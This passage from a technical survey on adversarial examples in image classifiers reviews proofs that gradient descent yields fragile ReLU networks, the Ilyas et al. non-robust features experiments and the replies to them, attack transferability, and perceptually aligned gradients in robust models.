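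This margin measures the output relative to the size of the weights, while robustness depends on distances between inputs. The two agree for a linear classifier, because its weights are also its slope. They can differ in a network with a hidden layer, as *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) shows with an example.

One example has 10,000 training inputs in 10,000 dimensions. Each input has a different coordinate set to 100 and the rest set to zero, and half the inputs are labeled +1 and half −1. The network has one hidden neuron per input, which reads that input's nonzero coordinate and adds to the output if the label is +1 or subtracts from it if the label is −1. In a "thresholded" version, each neuron divides its coordinate by 50, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive. In a "plain" version, each neuron divides its coordinate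 by 100 and subtracts nothing. Both versions output the correct label, exactly +1 or −1, on every training input, but the plain version has smaller weights and so a better margin.

The plain network is also far easier to fool. In the thresholded network, a neuron outputs zero until its coordinate exceeds 50, so no perturbation shorter than 50 changes a label. In the plain network, every neuron responds as soon as its coordinate exceeds zero. Suppose an attacker takes an input labelled +1 and adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 coordinates that belong to inputs labelled −1, a perturbation of length 2.8. Each of those neurons subtracts 0.0004 from the output, so together they subtract 2 and change it from +1 to −1.

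### When training ends at a fragile network

Vardi and colleagues prove a theorem about two-layer ReLU networks of any width. It assumes that the $m$ training inputs lie on a sphere of radius $\sqrt d$ in $d$ dimensions, that they are nearly perpendicular to one another, and that each label has a substantial share of them. Some network classifies all of these inputs correctly and tolerates perturbations of length proportional to $\sqrt d$. But for any network that satisfies the KKT conditions, an attacker can flip every predicted label with a single vector of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$, by adding it to the examples of one class and subtracting it from those of the other. If $m$ grows in proportion to $d$, that length does not grow with the dimension.

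The proof works because the KKT conditions make each neuron's weights a combination of the training examples that activate it. Neurons that raise the output point towards positive examples and away from negative ones, and neurons that lower it do the reverse. The attack vector is a scaled-down sum of all the positive examples minus all the negative ones. Subtracting it from a positive example weakens the neurons that raise the output and strengthens those that lower it. Some of the neurons that lower the output may be inactive at first, but the proof bounds how far they are from activating, so a short first part of the perturbation activates them all and the rest pushes the output below zero. The perturbation moves about $\sqrt d/m$, or $1/m$ of an example's length, along each of $m$ perpendicular directions, so its total length is about $\sqrt{d/m}$.

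The theorem applies only to training examples, and only when there are fewer of them than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues also ran experiments with up to $d^{1.5}$ examples. At least 92% of the examples ended up at or near the smallest margin, and one perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ flipped the network's predictions on all of these. Changing the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so there was no concept to learn, and training continued until the loss fell below $10^{-30}$.

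Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, extend the result to new inputs and much larger data sets. Their data form $k$ bell-shaped clusters around nearly perpendicular centres of length $\sqrt d$, and all points in a cluster share a label. They prove that a two-layer ReLU network trained by gradient flow to a small enough loss labels almost all new points correctly. But a single perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/k}$, added or subtracted according to the label, makes it mislabel almost all of them. A network with one thresholded neuron per cluster would tolerate perturbations of length $\sqrt d/8$. The number of clusters can grow roughly as $\sqrt d$, in which case the length of the perturbation that defeats the trained network grows only as $d^{1/4}$.

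This can be seen by comparison with a linear classifier whose weights are the sum of the positive centres minus the sum of the negative ones. It labels the clusters correctly, but it responds to movement along all $k$ centres, whereas near any given input the robust network responds to movement along only one. Frei and colleagues show that the trained network shares the linear classifier's sensitivity to all $k$ directions, although it is not linear. On these data, then, Goodfellow and colleagues were right about how the small changes add up.

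For these data, the theorem rules out several other explanations of the vulnerability. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, is robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ if the clusters are tight, so the training set contains enough information for robust classification. More examples from the same distribution would not help, since the result holds even when their number exceeds any fixed power of $d$. More neurons would not help either, even though under Bubeck and Sellke's law a smooth fit requires a large network. Because the fooling perturbation depends only on the cluster centres, it also fools networks trained on entirely different samples. Szegedy and colleagues saw this kind of transfer between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST.

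### Changing the activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, study nearly the same data, but with $K$ cluster centres that have length 1 and are exactly perpendicular. They conjecture that the neurons of a trained ReLU network line up with two directions, the average of the positive centres and the average of the negative ones.

Suppose there are 100 clusters, 50 of each label, and the input sits at a positive centre. The positive side of the network gives 1 and the negative side gives 0. An attacker moves the input by 0.01 away from every positive centre and by 0.01 towards every negative one. The positive side falls by 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, from 1 to 0.5, and the negative side rises from 0 to 0.5, so they cancel. This perturbation has length 0.1, or $1/\sqrt K$ for $K$ clusters.

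A network can instead give each centre its own neuron and cube the responses. After the same attack, the correct neuron outputs $0.99^3$, or about 0.97, while the 50 neurons for negative centres output a millionth each. Cubing suppresses weak responses, much as the threshold did in the earlier example. Min and Vidal prove that this network tolerates perturbations up to about 0.71. That is half the distance between two centres, the most any classifier could tolerate.

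The change also affects what the network learns. If the starting weights are very small, neurons first change direction and only later grow. With an ordinary ReLU, every example of the right class that activates a neuron pulls on it equally, so the neuron turns towards the average of those examples. Min and Vidal's "polynomial ReLU" multiplies the neuron's response by a power of the cosine of the angle between the input and the neuron's weights. Examples closer to the neuron's direction then pull harder, so it tends to settle on a single centre.

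Min and Vidal (2024) proved only that the two final networks differ in robustness, and supported the conjecture about training with a partial analysis and simulations. *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs* (Min and Vidal, 2025) proved the positive half of the conjecture, that gradient flow with the polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier without training on adversarial examples. The proof covers data from a Gaussian mixture model (GMM), which forms bell-shaped clusters, when the cluster centres are perpendicular. This result closely matches the wrong-inductive-bias diagnosis, since only the activation function has changed.

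### Changing the labels

In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the other half of the conjecture, that ReLU networks learn the averages. Their proof covers ordinary gradient descent over a finite number of steps, so the fragility does not depend on infinitely small steps or endless training. When the centres have length $\sqrt d$, the trained network fails at perturbations of order $\sqrt{d/k}$, although a network robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$ exists.

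They then kept the ReLU but changed the labels, training a similar network to identify which of the $k$ clusters an input came from. They summed the cluster probabilities within each class to get the binary prediction. Gradient descent now aligns each neuron with a single cluster centre, and the resulting classifier is robust to perturbations of order $\sqrt d$.

Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness, since Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies the clusters with almost no loss and is still fragile. Gradient descent does not find that network. It reaches the robust solution when trained with $k$ labels, even though it reaches the fragile one when trained with two.

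The proof assumes that the number of dimensions is at least of order $k^{10}$, where $k$ is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion. Li and colleagues say a weaker requirement may be possible, and their simulations with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions show the same pattern.

Tests on real images give weaker support for the same conclusion. When Min and Vidal trained small networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones, networks with higher powers in the activation function were more robust to a strong gradient attack. The neurons did not learn individual digits, though, so the theory does not fully explain the gain. Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 with either its ten classes or two groups of five, and those trained on ten classes were more robust when both were tested on the two-group question. But ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers already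 learn from ten labels, and the one that Salvatore and colleagues attacked at 8/255 classified no images correctly. If averaging explains that failure too, it must happen among features finer than the classes. Li and colleagues conjecture something similar and cite experiments in which labelling the parts of objects made recognition more robust.

### Gradient descent or the choices around it

Changing the objective can also change which solution gradient descent selects. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) proves that when logistic regression is trained on the worst-case loss under $L_\infty$ attacks, gradient descent converges to the direction with the largest margin after the attack. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives a similar result for a simplified transformer that infers the task from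 examples in its input. When only one layer is trained, gradient flow on the worst-case loss approaches the best achievable robust performance.

These results make it hard to attribute the fragility to gradient descent alone, because a different activation function, finer labels or a worst-case loss can each lead it to a robust solution in some idealised problem. The proofs of fragility assume ReLU units, coarse labels and average loss together. They do not show which of these causes the fragility, since changing either the activation or the labels is enough to produce a robust solution in the clustered case.

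Gradient descent can also be very slow to reach the most robust solution. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a network with two ReLU neurons and two training points, at −1 and +1 on a line. Gradient descent converges to the most robust boundary, which is at 0, but the remaining gap after $t$ steps shrinks only as $1/\ln t$. Under a standard random initialisation, a network that classifies both points correctly starts with its boundary at exactly 0, and training first moves the boundary away, much as ordinary training moved Gilmer and colleagues' network away from a perfect solution.

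In about a tenth of the successful runs, reducing the gap to 0.01 would take on the order of $10^{43}$ steps or more. But for a typical run in that tenth, the gap should be down to about 0.1 within half a million steps. The boundary is then already at nine-tenths of the best possible distance from the nearer point, so the delay reduces robustness only slightly in this example. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that larger networks are very unlikely to converge faster, since they can contain this small one as a part.

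### From two layers to deployed networks

The margin theorem covers deep homogeneous networks, but Vardi et al. and Frei et al. prove fragility only for two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Vardi et al. cite proofs that ReLU networks with random weights have small adversarial perturbations around any fixed input. Those proofs apply to networks before training, and training could remove the weakness or add to it.

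Experiments with deeper networks have not filled the gap. Ren, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, trained networks with three hidden layers one layer at a time, instead of sending an error signal back through the whole network. They also added a loss term that controls the distance between classes in each layer relative to the spread within each class. On MNIST and a greyscale version of CIFAR-10, these networks lost accuracy under attack more slowly than a conventionally trained one. But the main tests were undemanding, using only the one-step gradient attack and random noise. The method also changes both the loss and the training procedure, so the experiments can't separate their effects.

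The idealised data limit these proofs at least as much as the networks' depth does. Frei and colleagues' clusters are so few and so nearly perpendicular that a linear classifier can separate the two labels, which is not true of photographs of cats and dogs. The proofs measure perturbations in the $L_2$ norm, while most tests on images use $L_\infty$. They also leave constants unspecified, so they predict how fragility grows with the number of clusters but not how large a perturbation would fool a particular network.

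These proofs establish that a network can have ample data and capacity, generalise almost perfectly, and still be fragile even though a robust solution was available. Low test error is therefore no evidence that training has found a robust solution, even when one exists. The evidence that this happens with photographs is much weaker. It would be strong evidence if a new activation function made a large image classifier robust when trained to minimise average loss on the same photographs and labels. Min and Vidal's gains on MNIST are much weaker evidence than that.

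## Experiments on non-robust features in training data

Proofs about gradient descent rely on synthetic data, so they don't show what makes networks fragile on photographs. To study this, Ilyas and colleagues kept standard training but altered the photographs in the training set, so that a network could learn mainly from patterns that survive an attack or mainly from patterns that don't.

### Definitions

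In their framework, a feature is any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They scale each feature so that over the data it has an average of zero and a variance of 1. With two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, a feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho>0$, if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

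It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ from an allowed set $\Delta(x)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)} y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma\ge 0$, so an attacker can make its correlation with the label negative. In the example based on Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the average of the weak features has a correlation with the label of 0.89 before the attack and −0.89 after it, while the strong feature's correlation drops only from 0.90 to 0.86.

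A classifier in this framework computes a weighted sum of features and outputs its sign. Training it to minimize average loss does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful fragile one. For example, it does not favor ears and tails over an invisible texture that predicts "cat" just as well. This is why Ilyas and colleagues trace vulnerability to the dominant supervised learning paradigm.

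The formal definition lets in too much, however. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, examined linear features, which are weighted sums $a\cdot x$ of the pixel values divided by their standard deviation $\sigma_a$ over the data. Under an $L_2$ attack of size $\varepsilon$, the correlation of such a feature with the label becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_2}{\sigma_a}$$

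so a feature is fragile if images vary little in the direction $a$. Goh took the main directions in which CIFAR-10's trucks and frogs vary and found none that was both useful and fragile by itself. Adding up many fragile, barely useful directions did produce such a feature, much as in Tsipras and colleagues' problem. But so did mixing one robust, useful feature with one fragile, useless one. Imagine a good detector of dog shapes with an added term that stays near zero on real photographs and that an attacker can swing wildly. The mixture counts as useful and non-robust, although its useful part is robust and its fragile part is just a defect.

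Nakkiran calls the definition of non-robust features vacuous, because every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such counterparts, but they rely on their experiments to show that real networks use fragile patterns that predict the label on their own.

### Rebuilding images from a robust network

For the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 adversarially on CIFAR-10 with an $L_2$ budget of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly across the image, moves each pixel value by a little over two brightness steps. The network's final step computes a label from the numbers in its second-to-last layer, so the researchers treated those numbers as the features that the network uses.

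For each training image, they then picked a second one at random. They adjusted the second image's pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent until it produced nearly the same numbers in that layer as the first, and gave the result the first image's label. Whatever remains of the original second image has no systematic connection with that label. The rebuilt training set therefore keeps the features a robust network uses and scrambles the others, provided the adjustment doesn't also affect those.

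Finally, they trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary test images. As a control, they repeated the procedure using a conventionally trained network to rebuild the images. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set.

| Training images | Training method | No attack | $L_2$ budget 0.25 | $L_2$ budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Standard | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
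| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt from the robust network | Standard | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt from a standard network | Standard | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered robust accuracy by at most two percentage points. Networks with other architectures gave the same results, so the rebuilt images do not just encode the weights of the network that produced them. Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs into nine broad kinds of animal, but reported the robust accuracies only in a chart.

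This result complicates their claim about the paradigm. With a standard loss, architecture and optimiser, changing only the images raised accuracy at the smaller budget from 4% to 48%. Ilyas and colleagues themselves conclude that vulnerability is not necessarily tied to standard training and is also a property of the data set. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to six comments on their work in the online journal *Distill*, argues that the rebuilt set is a counterexample to any theory in which a standard ingredient, such as the ResNet design or stochastic gradient descent, makes networks vulnerable regardless of the data.

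But an adversarially trained network produced the rebuilt images, which no camera could have captured, so the rule that small changes to an image should not change its class still came indirectly from a worst-case loss. The new set also contains less information than the original, so it does not fill a gap in the data. Training on the original photographs with a worst-case loss gave far more robustness than training on the rebuilt images with an average loss. The experiment shows that suitably altered data can partly correct the effects of an average-loss objective, but it gives no reason to expect that more ordinary photographs would do so.

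Later tests found less robustness than the original figures suggest. Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with $L_\infty$ attacks. The network trained on rebuilt images kept 42.2% accuracy at a perturbation limit of 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where an adversarially trained network kept 61.6%. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, and measured about 12% accuracy at 4/255. When they trained without randomly flipping and cropping the images, accuracy fell to about 4%.

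Crawford and colleagues looked for the cause of this shortfall. At 8/255, about 90% of the successful attacks on their network also noticeably changed the outputs of other networks trained in the same way, so quirks of a single network could not explain most of the failures. They then rebuilt the images again, using the network trained on the first rebuilt set. The new images mostly resembled the random images they started from, as they do when a standard network is used, which showed that fragile features had come back. Crawford and colleagues argue that a data set does not determine which features a learner extracts from it, because robust patterns contain useful fragile ones. On that account, cleaning the images cannot replace changing how the network learns.

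### Training on labels that look wrong

The second experiment tests whether fragile patterns are enough to classify new photographs. Ilyas and colleagues trained a standard network, then perturbed each training image by an $L_2$ distance of at most 0.5 until the network gave it a chosen wrong label. They paired each perturbed image with that wrong label, so to a person the new set looks like the original photographs with incorrect labels. They trained a new network from scratch on this set and tested it on ordinary test images with the correct labels.

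The experiment used two methods to choose the wrong labels. In the random version, the target was picked at random from all the classes. In the deterministic version, each image got the label of the next class on the list, so every dog was labeled "frog". For Restricted ImageNet, whose images are larger, the perturbation budget was 3.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
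|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, shifted wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 11% on Restricted ImageNet. The shifted version is the stricter test because the visible content is consistently matched with the wrong label. Someone who learned from the shapes in these pictures would call every dog a frog and score zero. The CIFAR-10 network gave the correct label to 43.7% of test images and the shifted label to only 16.2%.

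Ilyas and colleagues also made perturbations of the same size with an adversarially trained network, which does not rely on fragile patterns. A new network trained on that shifted set gave the correct label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time, so it learned almost nothing about the real classes from the perturbations.

Other teams have reported similar results, including on other data. On CIFAR-10, Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with shifted labels. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the method to five medical image datasets, where the images would again look unchanged and mislabeled to a specialist.

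The shifted version addresses Goh's mixtures. If a network's fragile feature were a good dog detector with a useless term attached, the attack would alter only the useless term. The picture would still show a dog under the label "frog", and a new network would learn to call dogs frogs. The shifted version also counts against overfitting as the whole explanation, because perturbations that exploited accidents of one training set would teach a new network nothing about photographs outside it. Ilyas and colleagues expect that robust learning may need more examples, as Schmidt and colleagues found in their model, because a robust learner cannot use some of the information in each image.

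Nakkiran points out that the classes are interchangeable in this experiment, so the same perturbations must also work when the training labels are correct. An attacker could therefore make the resulting network give a shifted label to about 43.7% of test images by imperceptibly altering every training image.

### Leaked features and copied networks

Two of the *Distill* comments offered other explanations for the relabelling result. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also shifted robust features slightly towards the target class. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its correlation with the label, but an attack that targets "cat" may raise the feature by 0.1, and a new network could learn this slight correlation. To measure the effect, Goh trained a linear classifier on ten features that are provably robust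 within an $L_2$ distance of 0.25.

On CIFAR-10 with random labels, this classifier reached 23.5% accuracy, so robust features could account for a substantial part of the full network's 63.3%. A more flexible classifier might find more leakage. With shifted labels, the same classifier reached only 6.8%, which is worse than guessing. The random-label experiment is therefore weaker evidence than its higher accuracy suggests, and the case for non-robust features depends mainly on the shifted-label experiment.

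*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) showed that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images are not perturbed. Wallace trained a network on CIFAR-10 for two passes through the data, after which it classified 63.1% of test images correctly. Wallace then used it to label the training images and kept only the 18,768 that it got wrong. A new network trained only on these images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another experiment, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing, so that a dress might be labeled "8". A second network trained on the clothing with those labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

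Wallace concludes that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, so a second network trained on them partly copies the first, a process known as distillation. Engstrom and colleagues reply that copying features is what they had proposed. If the first network calls a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, the second network learns the same association, which also helps it recognize real frogs. Copying would not make the second network accurate on new photographs if the copied features were useless there.

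The reply is persuasive but limited. Wallace's result still shows that learning from wrong labels does not by itself reveal a fragile feature, since a green background is neither small nor invisible. In the shifted experiment, the perturbation budget supplies the evidence of fragility, because everything outside the perturbation supports the wrong class. The experiment does not establish how the network represents the information in the perturbation, and Gorton and Lewis's superposition is a rival account of that representation.

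### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran asked whether an attack could succeed without using predictive patterns at all. An ordinary attack follows the gradient towards the target class, and part of that direction may reflect real properties of the class. Pushing a dog towards "plane", for instance, may make the picture slightly bluer. Nakkiran's attack tries to fool one network $f$ into giving the target label $t$ while ten others, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, still give the correct label $y$. It minimises

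$$L(f,x,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,x,y)$$

At the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, this attack produced the target label 98.6% of the time, and an ordinary attack did so 99.6% of the time. But newly trained networks gave the target label for only 0.8% of Nakkiran's examples, compared with 52.1% of the ordinary ones.

When Nakkiran ran the shifted-label experiment on these examples, the new network classified only 2.5% of ordinary test images correctly and gave the shifted label to 75.9%, because it had learned from the visible shapes. Crawford and colleagues confirmed the low accuracy, getting 7.8% with shifted labels and 11.3% with random ones. So most images have adversarial examples that contain almost no reusable information.

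Nakkiran's comparison also qualifies the original finding. With an ordinary attack at 8/255, the new network gave the correct label to 23.7% of test images and the shifted label to 40.4%, so it learned something from the perturbations but relied more on the visible content. In Ilyas and colleagues' version, the network relied more on the perturbations. The result depends on the attack and the network, so the experiments do not show that networks generally rely more on fragile patterns than on robust ones.

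Nakkiran built a toy problem in which fragility does not come from predictive patterns. Each image is nearly all black or all white, with a little pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run roughly from −1 to 1, and a simple linear classifier tolerates changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on 10,000 examples until it fitted 99.9% of them, including the wrong labels, failed on almost every test image after a change of 0.01. It was still robust after a single pass through the data. The network became fragile by bending its decision boundary around mislabelled images. Under Bubeck and Sellke's law, a smooth function needs very many parameters to fit noise this closely. Stopping training early or correcting the labels would prevent the fragility.

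Engstrom and colleagues accept all of this. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing defects will therefore not eliminate adversarial vulnerability. This claim is weaker than their original title suggests, but it is enough to refute the theory that vulnerability consists entirely of defects.

### Why attacks transfer

Shared fragile features would explain why attacks transfer between networks, as they do in Tsipras and colleagues' problem. To test this explanation on photographs, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the shifted set they had made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that then scored highest on ordinary test images were also the ones whose normally trained versions were most often fooled by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Engstrom and colleagues added Nakkiran's examples to the chart of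 these results. Those examples fell on the same trend line, since they almost never transferred and networks learned almost nothing from them.

Five architectures is a small sample, and similarity to the ResNet-50 could raise both numbers. Attacks also transfer for other reasons. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks made with adversarially trained networks transfer better than those made with standard networks, and attributes this to the adversarially trained networks' reliance on parts of objects that people also recognise. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds strong transfer among adversarially trained classifiers, even across architectures, but weak transfer when either is a standard network. Transfer is therefore evidence that networks are sensitive to the same patterns, but those patterns need not be invisible to people or fragile.

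Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, question the division between robust and fragile features. A fragile feature might respond to a small part of the robust pattern that makes up a dog, such as the texture of its nose, or to an artefact of the data set that has nothing to do with dogs. To distinguish these possibilities, they trained networks on the perturbed, wrongly labelled images and tested them on images rebuilt from a robust network. If the fragile features were unrelated artefacts, these networks should do no better than chance.

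With random labels, the CIFAR-10 network reached 21% to 23% accuracy on images rebuilt from adversarially trained networks. With shifted labels, it reached 11% to 14%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. The result was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the shifted-label network reached 22% to 24%, compared with 11% for guessing. Springer and colleagues conclude that at least some fragile features belong to the same patterns as robust ones. But the test assumes that the rebuilt images contain only robust features, and Crawford and colleagues' results cast doubt on that assumption.

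Springer and colleagues also found that attacks transferred best from networks with slight adversarial training. Targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label, succeeded far more often on other networks when they were built on a network trained with an $L_2$ budget of about 1/16 than when they were built on a standard network. For untargeted attacks, which succeed if they cause any error, the advantage disappeared at larger training budgets. If the most widely shared features are slightly robust parts of recognisable objects, a perturbation can look like noise even though the feature it targets does not.

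### Other training objectives

Li, Wang and colleagues argue that a pattern is not useful just because it helps with one task, since a meaningless mark stamped on every picture of a cat would predict "cat". They require a truly useful feature to help under several ways of learning, and they compared ordinary supervised training with three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning matches altered copies of the same picture, masked image modelling fills in hidden patches, and diffusion models remove added noise. The researchers trained a model with each method on the rebuilt images, then fitted a simple linear classifier to the model's internal outputs.

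On CIFAR-10, images rebuilt from a robust network preserved at least 79% of the accuracy that each of the four methods reached with ordinary images. Images rebuilt from a standard network preserved 43% of that accuracy under contrastive learning and 31% under the worst-performing method. Fragile features from a contrastive network were also specialised to contrastive learning. Another contrastive network trained on them reached 60% accuracy, but a supervised network reached only 19%.

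Adversarial examples transferred well between supervised models with different architectures but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the architecture was the same. In one test, an attack on the contrastive loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.5% to 70.3%, whereas an attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.8%.

Li, Wang and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a learning paradigm. Such features can still help predict labels, which is all that Ilyas and colleagues' definition requires. A method that reconstructs missing patches may not learn a faint pattern because the pattern contributes little to its loss. But the finding ties non-robust features more closely to the training objective than the original experiments did. Training without labels is also unlikely to be enough to prevent adversarial vulnerability,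 since methods that do so learn non-robust features of their own.

### How much comes from each source

Crawford and colleagues' comparison with four other networks offers a way to tell the two kinds of adversarial example apart. They divided the change in the four networks' average output by the typical distance between ordinary images of the two classes. If the ratio is near 1, the other networks respond as they would to a real change of class. A ratio below 0.1 indicates what they call an adversarial bug, a flaw specific to one network.

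A second check supports the distinction. Images attacked at a budget of 16/255 were randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time. Examples made with Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 86% of the time, so, unlike the ordinary ones, they depended on exact pixel positions and values.

Bugs made up most of the successful attacks at 1/255, 39.6% at 3/255, 14.5% at 5/255 and almost none at 8/255. These figures measure how often an ordinary gradient attack uses bugs, not how much of the vulnerability is due to them. At 8/255 the ordinary attack nearly always uses shared features, but Nakkiran's attack avoided them at the same budget and still succeeded 98.6% of the time. A standard CIFAR-10 network is therefore open to both kinds of attack on almost every image at 8/255, and removing only one weakness would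 leave it nearly as exposed as before.

The two weaknesses also have different remedies. Crawford and colleagues measured the smallest $L_\infty$ change that manipulates shared features enough to fool the network. It averaged about 3 brightness steps for a standard network and was the same after sharpness-aware minimisation, the method that had reduced the number of bugs. In these experiments, only adversarial training, which uses a worst-case objective, made the features much harder to manipulate, raising the average to about 13 steps.

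### Whether relying on fragile patterns is an error

Standard training favors patterns that improve predictions, even fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues make this precise for two classes with Gaussian distributions. The most accurate classifier gives extra weight to directions in which the data vary little, because a small shift there is strong evidence of which class an input belongs to. An attacker who measures changes by straight-line distance can therefore shift the classifier's output with a small change to an image in those directions.

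Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first averages +1 or −1 depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages +0.1 or −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Either number alone gives the right class 97.7% of the time. The best classifier combines them, gives the second number ten times the weight of the first, and is right 99.8% of the time. An attack that moves the input a distance of 0.2, almost entirely by changing the second number, cuts this classifier's accuracy to 49%. An attack of the same size would cut the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the first number from 97.7% to 94.5%. Ilyas and colleagues prove that adversarial training shifts a classifier toward relying on features like the first number, by making it treat directions in which the data vary little as if they varied more.

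The best classifier in this example has made no mistake by the standard of its objective. It is less certain that real networks gain accuracy in the same way. The relabelling experiment shows that fragile patterns can predict labels by themselves, but not that they improve accuracy for a network that already uses the robust ones. Adversarial training lowered the ordinary accuracy of Ilyas and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network by 4.4 percentage points, which suggests that fragile patterns do improve accuracy, but a shortage of data for robust learning could also explain the loss. Ilyas and colleagues also describe a problem in which one classifier is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, yet training with standard losses still produces a fragile one, because those losses don't penalize the use of a fragile pattern even when accuracy doesn't require it.

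*Natural Jammers* (2026) documents non-robust features that mislead standard networks even on unaltered photographs. Such errors raise the ordinary loss, so standard training discourages them, but it doesn't discourage reliance on patterns that help on ordinary images and fail only under attack.

Non-robust features predict labels on new images, so a network that learns them can improve on its own objective while remaining easy to fool. That is what misspecification means here, and this diagnosis fits these features better than a diagnosis of a repairable defect or a simple shortage of photographs. Nakkiran's examples are different, and at least some of them come from overfitting that better training could remove. The evidence for this division comes mostly from small images and convolutional networks. The division also assumes that a pattern people cannot see should not decide the label,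 which is a judgement about human vision that experiments on training sets cannot settle.

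## Perceptually aligned gradients in robust models

The input gradient measures how much a network's loss, or its score for one class, would change with a slight change in each pixel value. Attackers use it to choose perturbations. Researchers can also display it as a picture of what the network is sensitive to, which is a more direct way to study the patterns the network uses than altering its training set.

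Tsipras and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each input pixel. The resulting pictures look like noise for conventionally trained networks, even though these networks classify well, but they trace the edges and outlines of the object for adversarially trained ones. To make the pictures, the researchers only rescaled the values and clipped the extremes.

The contrast is more striking when researchers follow the gradient for many steps and let the image change far more than adversarial training allows. A standard network's gradient produces a grainy copy of the original, while an adversarially trained network's gradient adds visible features of another class, and the result can often pass for a member of that class. Researchers call gradients that add such features perceptually aligned.

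Tsipras and colleagues attribute the alignment to the choice of perturbations. People ignore tiny pixel changes, so a network that has learned to ignore them must get its accuracy from patterns closer to the ones people use. If so, standard networks have learned something other than the intended concept, and training with a different objective brings networks closer to it.

### Making pictures with a classifier

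Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used the effect to generate pictures. They started from a random blur with a class's typical colours and variation, then followed the gradient to raise an adversarially trained ResNet-50's score for that class. Their ImageNet network classified only 45% of photographs correctly, yet it produced recognisable pictures of many classes.

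These pictures did better on one common measure, the Inception score, than those of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The score depends on how confidently another classifier recognises the pictures, and it was 259 for the robust network, 233 for BigGAN and 332 for real photographs. But Santurkar and colleagues point out that the pictures are themselves adversarial examples, so they tend to fool the classifier that does the scoring. BigGAN did much better on the Fréchet distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real pictures (7.4 against 36.0, where lower is better).

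The method also depends on what the task requires a network to learn. Santurkar and colleagues had trouble turning horses into zebras with networks trained against $L_\infty$ attacks. They suggest that when a task is too simple, a network may rely on the background instead of the animal. A network can be robust to small changes and still use the background as a shortcut, because the background is plainly visible.

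### Adversarial training or robustness

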